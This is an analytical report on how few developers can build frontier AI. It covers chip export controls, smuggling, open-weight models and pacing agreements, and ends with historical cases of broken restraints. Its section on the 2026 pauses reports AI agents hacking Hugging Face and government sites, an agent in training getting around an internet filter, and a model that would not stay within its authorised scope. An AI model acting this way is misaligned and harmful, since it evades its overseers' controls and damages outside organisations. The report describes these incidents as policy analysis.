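About nine companies in two countries can train a model at or near the frontier. In May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model above 155 on Epoch AI's capability index. The best models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 150 and 152. xAI and China's DeepSeek, whose 2025 models scored around 147, bring the count to nine. The count is rough because a government or a cloud company could join by spending enough.

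Few other actors have the chips to do it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's total. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a few cloud companies could stop some of them by refusing to rent them chips.

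A company short of chips can still stay close to the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Z.ai was only several months behind.

Moonshot and Z.ai also publish the weights (parameters) of their leading models, so anyone with a small cluster of chips can run them. Weaker models need even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. So millions of people can run a model close to last year's best, though only a few companies can build the current best.

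### What the controls cover

American law requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries. It also requires one for sales to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, says the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

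| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | The limits become tighter and cover more chips |
| December 2024 | The controls reach more goods made abroad with American technology |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorts countries into tiers and adds controls on model weights, but nobody ever enforces it |
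| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits, also needs a licence; Washington relents in July |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | The controls extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the Diffusion Rule is repealed |

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that each H200 sold to China had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% charge. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

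Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the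 chip supplier knew it needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The limit is low enough to stop a frontier training run, which would take 750 chips more than 40 years. But at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the same chips would need about three months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, a model Moonshot published in January 2026. They could also run a great many agents.

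The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed its controls on exporting model weights. Officials can still restrict a particular model by letter, as they did with Anthropic's in June, but they have to notice the danger first.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate of smuggling, estimates that smugglers had brought China the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power, and roughly as much as xAI had. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

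Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first counted chips leaving legal supply chains. Cases in indictments and press investigations added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. After adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, Epoch AI got about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

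The two results are close, but each depends on a guess about what nobody has seen. Epoch AI thinks investigators might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. Known cases involve 300,000 chips, so the total would be 375,000 if investigators detected 80% and three million if they detected 10%.

Customs records are separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. All this makes it hard to conclude that smuggling is negligible, though the estimated total could be off by a factor of two or more.

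### Chips that report their location

A typical smuggler buys chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. By the time anyone investigates, the shell company may have disappeared. A chip that regularly reported its location would make such smuggling harder.

One popular method of verifying a chip's location, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is to time the chip's reply to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A smuggler can also unplug the chip, and officials would then know that something may be wrong but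 not where the chip went.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but that version didn't require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Congress now looks likely to pass something stronger. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an AI safety campaigner who gave at least a couple of the pending chip bills up to a 65% chance of passing. The same day, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of the three, as Eastland describes its current text, would make the Commerce Department require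 either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The other two would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies renting out its chips to run software that can show American auditors where the chips are. This makes the objection much weaker, though tracking is easier when a customer runs the software willingly than when a smuggler tampers with it.

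### Whether controls keep rivals few and behind

China is short of chips. Huawei, its leading designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason to keep the export controls.

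It is harder to show that export controls keep the number of rivals small. They may well have stopped some Chinese companies from trying, but at least four have come within months of the frontier anyway. The controls also do not reduce the number of American developers, who are currently the most likely to connect the most capable systems to the real world. The controls most clearly limit how many frontier-sized training runs China can do at once.

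Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears so quickly. But a gap in test scores also shrinks when both sides approach full marks, and the gap measured in months has been steadier.

Hacking ability is a good test case. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But in October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind on cyber tests, so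 Amodei's estimate held up fairly well.

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chips, and American officials gave this as a reason for allowing H200 sales. Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year, which supports this view. But China seems to want independence whether or not the United States sells it chips. When the United States offered weaker chips in 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two of them, ostensibly to help domestic manufacturers, according to the Institute for Progress. So selling more chips would probably add to China's supply without doing much to stop its own production.

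The diplomatic harm is easier to see. SemiAnalysis reports that China responded to American measures by cutting off rare earths and magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get them back. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in November Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Even so, the rental rule came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi, and the two still announced joint guardrails on AI that week. Controls evidently make talks harder without preventing them. They also give Washington something to trade, but if it trades them for minerals, it can't also trade them for restraint on AI.

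### Published, stolen and copied models

A company without the chips to train a frontier model can still get one, most easily by waiting for open-weight models to catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. An October 2025 estimate was three months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests and closed models often exist for months before release.

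Models four months behind are close enough to be both useful and dangerous. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic its money. They can also help attackers, because a published security fix can show where the flaw is. In tests Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 took fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

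Theft would spread a model to fewer people, since a thief who wanted an advantage would probably keep it secret. But it could happen much sooner, because an intelligence service could steal a model before its release. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary gigabit connection. At one megabit a second it would take about three months, so limiting how fast data can leave a building helps, but a company with millions of customers has to send out far more than one megabit a second.

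Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat strong security for model weights as an unsolved research problem. They also note that it conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require stealing anything. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a near-frontier one, though Chinese developers also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. Chip controls can't stop distillation. Developers can slow it by getting better at detecting suspicious customers, or prevent it by keeping a model in-house.

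### If training keeps getting cheaper

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips today, about as many as OpenAI probably used for Astra. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same result after *t* years needs

100,000 / *g*^*t* chips.

That is about 410 chips after five years at a threefold yearly gain, or about 13 at a sixfold gain. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary source, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. The table includes those rates too.

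| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (doubling every 14 months) | 55,000 | 17,000 | 5,100 |
| 2.8-fold (doubling every 8 months) | 35,000 | 4,400 | 550 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 3,700 | 410 |
| 5.3-fold (doubling every 5 months) | 19,000 | 680 | 24 |
| 6-fold | 17,000 | 460 | 13 |

These differences matter for enforcement. Intelligence agencies might well find a site with 5,100 chips, but a group of 13 H100s would be too small to require registration even under the MIRI draft.

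Comparing real models doesn't settle the rate. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 11 times less computation to train than GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier and scored slightly higher. It took 86 times less than xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower. The estimates for both American models are speculative, and the rate depends heavily on which of them is compared with Kimi K2.5. Some of the reduction may also come from distillation, which works only while somebody else has a better model to copy.

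The figures at the bottom of the table may be unrealistic. Thirteen H100s have about 1,040 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several bytes per parameter, so the model would have to be far smaller than today's largest. A developer also needs chips for experiments before the final run. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't account for continuing improvements in chips.

The most advanced models would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew at that rate for five years, they would use almost 100 times as much computation as today, and would also benefit from the better methods. Whoever trained an Astra-class model on 410 chips would be far behind. That would be some comfort if the danger came from being ahead of everyone else, as in a contest between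 armies, but little if an Astra-class system could help a small group make a pathogen, because a better model elsewhere doesn't make the pathogen any less deadly.

### Delay is not prevention

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can switch it off. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and no single actor decides whether the model gets connected to the real world. Suppose 30,000 people download a model and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of connecting it to something dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does is about 95%.

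A few people can still prevent this only before a model is published. Most of the companies that publish near-frontier models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could probably stop most releases. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models, according to Singh, but a ban would mainly affect American users because copies would stay available everywhere else.

Chip controls can delay the spread of such models beyond a few companies, perhaps by months and possibly by years. The delay is useful if defenders repair software or governments negotiate in the meantime, but controls alone can't keep a given capability scarce forever as training gets cheaper.

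Better measurements would show how much delay export controls cause. Auditors could pick 300 exported chips at random and try to locate them. If they found every one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of exported chips were missing, which is far more informative than a count of indictments. Each year, a trusted team could also try to reproduce the previous year's frontier model with as few chips as possible, once with distillation and once without. If the number of chips needed fell threefold a year without distillation, governments could expect chip controls to lose much of their effect within five years. If it fell only with distillation, protecting the best models from copying would matter more than counting chips.

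## Whether one company's move makes the others hurry

Keeping the number of frontier developers small helps less if each speeds up whenever another moves. The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

### After ChatGPT

Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built in. Ten days later Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because longer ones had produced hostile and bizarre replies.

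The language models behind Google's Bard and Microsoft's new Bing existed before ChatGPT was released. Google had shown LaMDA, the model behind Bard, in May 2021. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT's release probably explains why Google released Bard when it did, after keeping LaMDA mostly in-house for 21 months. The case is weaker for Microsoft, which might have launched something similar in spring 2023 anyway.

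If this is typical, a rival's move mainly speeds up release. A company can decide within weeks to release a system it already has, but it can't train a new one that fast.

Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared his own code red at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Google has OpenAI rattled. Why that’s a problem for Oracle and Microsoft*, he moved resources to ChatGPT and postponed advertising, a personal assistant, and AI agents for health and shopping. Competition therefore sped up work on the chatbot but delayed several products that would have acted in the world for their users. Google had just released a version of Gemini 3 after delaying it for safety evaluations, so companies sometimes wait even when they are competing.

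### Rivalry in the companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. In that April's update, OpenAI added a clause that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

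The third condition is reasonable for some dangers but not for others. If criminals can already get hacking help from a rival's unguarded model, a second such model may add little danger. But if the danger is a system escaping its developer's control, each new system adds a separate chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 10% risk of disaster, the combined risk is 19%, so the second adds almost as much as the first.

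Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The Decoder pointed out that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at its highest level, Critical. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for hacking. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

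Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

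There is a decent argument that a company should hold back only if its competitors do too. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one will build the dangerous system anyway. A conditional promise is more believable than an unconditional one, because the company has less reason to break it.

If a company may relax its safeguards whenever a rival releases a dangerous system without proper ones, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest, much as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance of doing this in a given year, there is a 41% chance that the company will be free to relax its safeguards. A condition that requires a company to stop only if it is ahead is even worse when the two leaders are level, because neither has to stop.

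### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers slowed down anyway in the second half of 2026, which gives some idea of how rivals respond when a competitor holds back.

| Who and when | What stopped | What went on | What a rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training to prepare models for release, its largest planned run of that type, and much work on Astra and hacking | Work that met a stricter security standard | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
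| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Work with weaker models | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2, released in November | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
| Anthropic, November to January | The main training of its next model, and the general release of some advanced models | Smaller research projects, and the launch of two new Claude models on 9 November | The last of those Gemini 4 models came out on 18 November |

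The August pause mostly affected *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after it judged that Astra might be critically good at hacking. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, says of the stricter requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

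OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later OpenAI began releasing the model with stronger safeguards. The pause may have made Astra safer, but delayed it by weeks at most.

The September pause was more interesting because it covered tool use as well as training. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when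 it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A developer that stops its best models from using tools is disconnecting them from the real world, which many people say no company would do by itself.

About a week later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Within about two months, by November, the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil.

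Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also restricted internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

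This counts against Transformer's headline, because the pause was voluntary. It also partly answers Infobae's September complaint that the only thing Anthropic would do alone was let others monitor it.

### What the rivals did

Rivals didn't stop, but it is much harder to show that they hurried. xAI released Grok 4.6 six days before OpenAI announced its training pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report about GPT-6.1, but it must have started work on the model long before. Anthropic disclosed its delay on 30 November, 12 days after the last Gemini 4 release, so Google was hardly reacting to the disclosure.

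The releases don't seem to have made the others drop their precautions either. According to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic still held off training its next model through November. But both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, they said they meant to slow the pace, not to stop.

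Two companies slowing down in the same months also doesn't show that one company's restraint leads others to hold back. Anthropic had suspended outside hacking tests and some risky training in August, after its own models broke into other organisations. A shared scare could have caused both pauses even if neither company was watching the other.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks overall, because its smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the time.

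The leading companies are close enough for one company's move to matter to the others. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports Google's own comparison, in which Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on a general index of AI ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. Google has a larger model than Neon, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger models than the two in the comparison.

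A permanent precaution can delay a company more than a pause does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If computing power were all that limited OpenAI's progress, a year's work would take about ten weeks longer. That is longer than Anthropic's delay, and it would recur every year. A company's running costs, as well as its announcements, can therefore help show whether it is accepting a real disadvantage.

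Investors, at least, didn't seem alarmed when Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Its shares rose 5% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a listed company must expect its share price to fall if it waits that long.

### Pulling others along

Amodei admits in his November essay that Anthropic makes other companies hurry, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a leader can make up for this through what he calls a *race to the top*, in which good practices spread because staff and customers want them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

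thezvi replies that this runs two races at once. Anthropic induces others to be more responsible and also to build superintelligence sooner, which is a bad bargain if the responsible practices aren't good enough. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set a good example from second place.

OpenAI quickly promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is good evidence that some practices spread. But letting inspectors in does little to slow a company down. A practice that takes time is a much harder test of the theory, and no other company matched Anthropic's six weeks in the days after the announcement.

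### Calls to slow down together

Each company would lose less by waiting if its rivals waited too. Employees of AI companies jointly called for this in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem.

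Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. The versions differed a good deal. Musk doubted research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under that approach, each developer could still connect its best model to its own operations.

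Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So the heads of three leading companies agreed with Amodei in principle, but without the support of the two governments that could have held them to it.

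### The law against agreeing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output or innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm adds that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

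On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They allege that the slowdown harms people who pay for the companies' products, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

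According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The following day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

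A public promise reassures rivals, but the more definite it is, the more it looks like an illegal agreement. A company can avoid this problem by delaying alone, as Anthropic did, but then it bears the whole burden of the delay.

The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption without much success. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms, even though Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

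Regulators have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement kept a safer product off the market. An agreement to slow AI capabilities is meant to improve safety, but an antitrust exemption broad enough to allow it could also cover an agreement to spend less on safety. The government could reduce this risk by attending the talks, publishing what the companies agreed and letting the exemption expire after a year.

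### Who gains from a slowdown

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the charge that Amodei's rules would hold back Anthropic's competitors. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, so Accenture could lose a lot of money by being critical. Other people saw the September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

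The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak.

Still, the motive matters less than who is held back. A slowdown that binds everyone suits whoever is ahead when it starts, so a leader's support for one proves little about its sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than either of Amodei's essays, because a delay that binds only the leader helps its rivals. It would be stronger evidence if an outsider could confirm that the company had been ready to start training in November.

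### Telling haste from coincidence

Release dates alone can't show whether one company's move changed another's plans. Each developer could give its embedded evaluators a sealed list of planned release dates and the testing time set aside for each model. After a rival's launch, the evaluators would check whether the developer had made any release dates earlier or shortened any tests. If companies normally bring forward one release in ten, they would bring forward four or more out of ten by chance only about 1% of the time, so seeing that many after major launches would be strong evidence that they were hurrying.

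The antitrust suit might produce similar evidence sooner. The plaintiffs have no internal documents yet, but if the case gets far enough, the companies may have to hand over their schedules and their emails about each other's plans.

If Anthropic decides in January to wait longer because it hasn't met its own standard, even as Google keeps releasing models, that would be good evidence that a developer can hold back under pressure. If it starts training on time, the embedded evaluators will need to say whether the safeguards were ready.

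## What happened when lone actors broke restraints on other technologies

No agreement to hold back on AI has lasted long enough to show how such agreements end, so both sides argue from other technologies. People who think somebody will always defect point to the countries that got nuclear weapons despite a treaty. Many more countries didn't get them, and people who want restraint can point to those.

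Four cases are useful here because in each one somebody broke a restraint that most others were keeping. He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme, producers in China illegally made the gas CFC-11, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A scientist and a professional norm

In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui told a genetics conference in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, as GeekWire reports. He wanted to make the girls less vulnerable to HIV. Most scientists in the field thought it was much too early to try gene editing in a pregnancy. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no penalty.

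According to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, a court found that the scientist had forged approvals from ethics boards to recruit couples. MyJoyOnline reports that the court also found he had seen a chance to make money. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none told the public. The public found out only because he wanted credit for the work, and by then the gene-edited twins had been born.

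Other scientists condemned him immediately, but the legal response took 13 months. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to CGTN's *Chinese researcher gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene editing* (2019). One colleague also went to prison and another got a suspended sentence, NDTV reports. The court confirmed that a third edited baby had been born from a second pregnancy, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*. In 2021, China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

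In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to do something similar, but nobody announced another such birth in the years after the verdict.

Laboratories kept the norm more reliably than its famous failure suggests. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could have done this experiment in each of the six years between the invention of CRISPR, the editing tool he used, and his announcement. One known violation would then mean that a laboratory broke the norm about once in 6,000 years of work. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 breaks it in a given year would still be about 15%. The number of laboratories is a guess, but the calculation shows how a norm that nearly everyone keeps can still fail because of the unilateralist's curse.

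Norms and national laws have worked even better with human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, yet there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human baby. Anyone who did would probably be prosecuted and gain little besides notoriety.

An AI company may gain customers and revenue by ignoring a norm. Geneticists depend on their profession for jobs, grants and publication, while a rich company can manage without its competitors' approval.

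### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

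The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many people on the Soviet side didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders were acting partly out of fear that the American program had continued, they were in something like a trust dilemma, and such visits might have helped 20 years earlier.

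In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly raised its suspicions within a year but couldn't prove them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided much firmer evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

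Other governments responded to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme with private pressure and requests for visits, but imposed no serious penalty. Iraq and South Africa also had secret biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, though it is hard to show that either was copying the Soviet Union. The United States didn't restart its own programme.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a bad precedent for any agreement that nobody can check. Tens of thousands of people kept the program secret fairly well for over a decade, and even a fatal accident didn't settle whether the Soviet Union was violating its agreement. But the country seems to have gained very little from the weapons it hid.

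### A banned gas that anyone could measure

CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, therefore required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries reported almost no production after 2006.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

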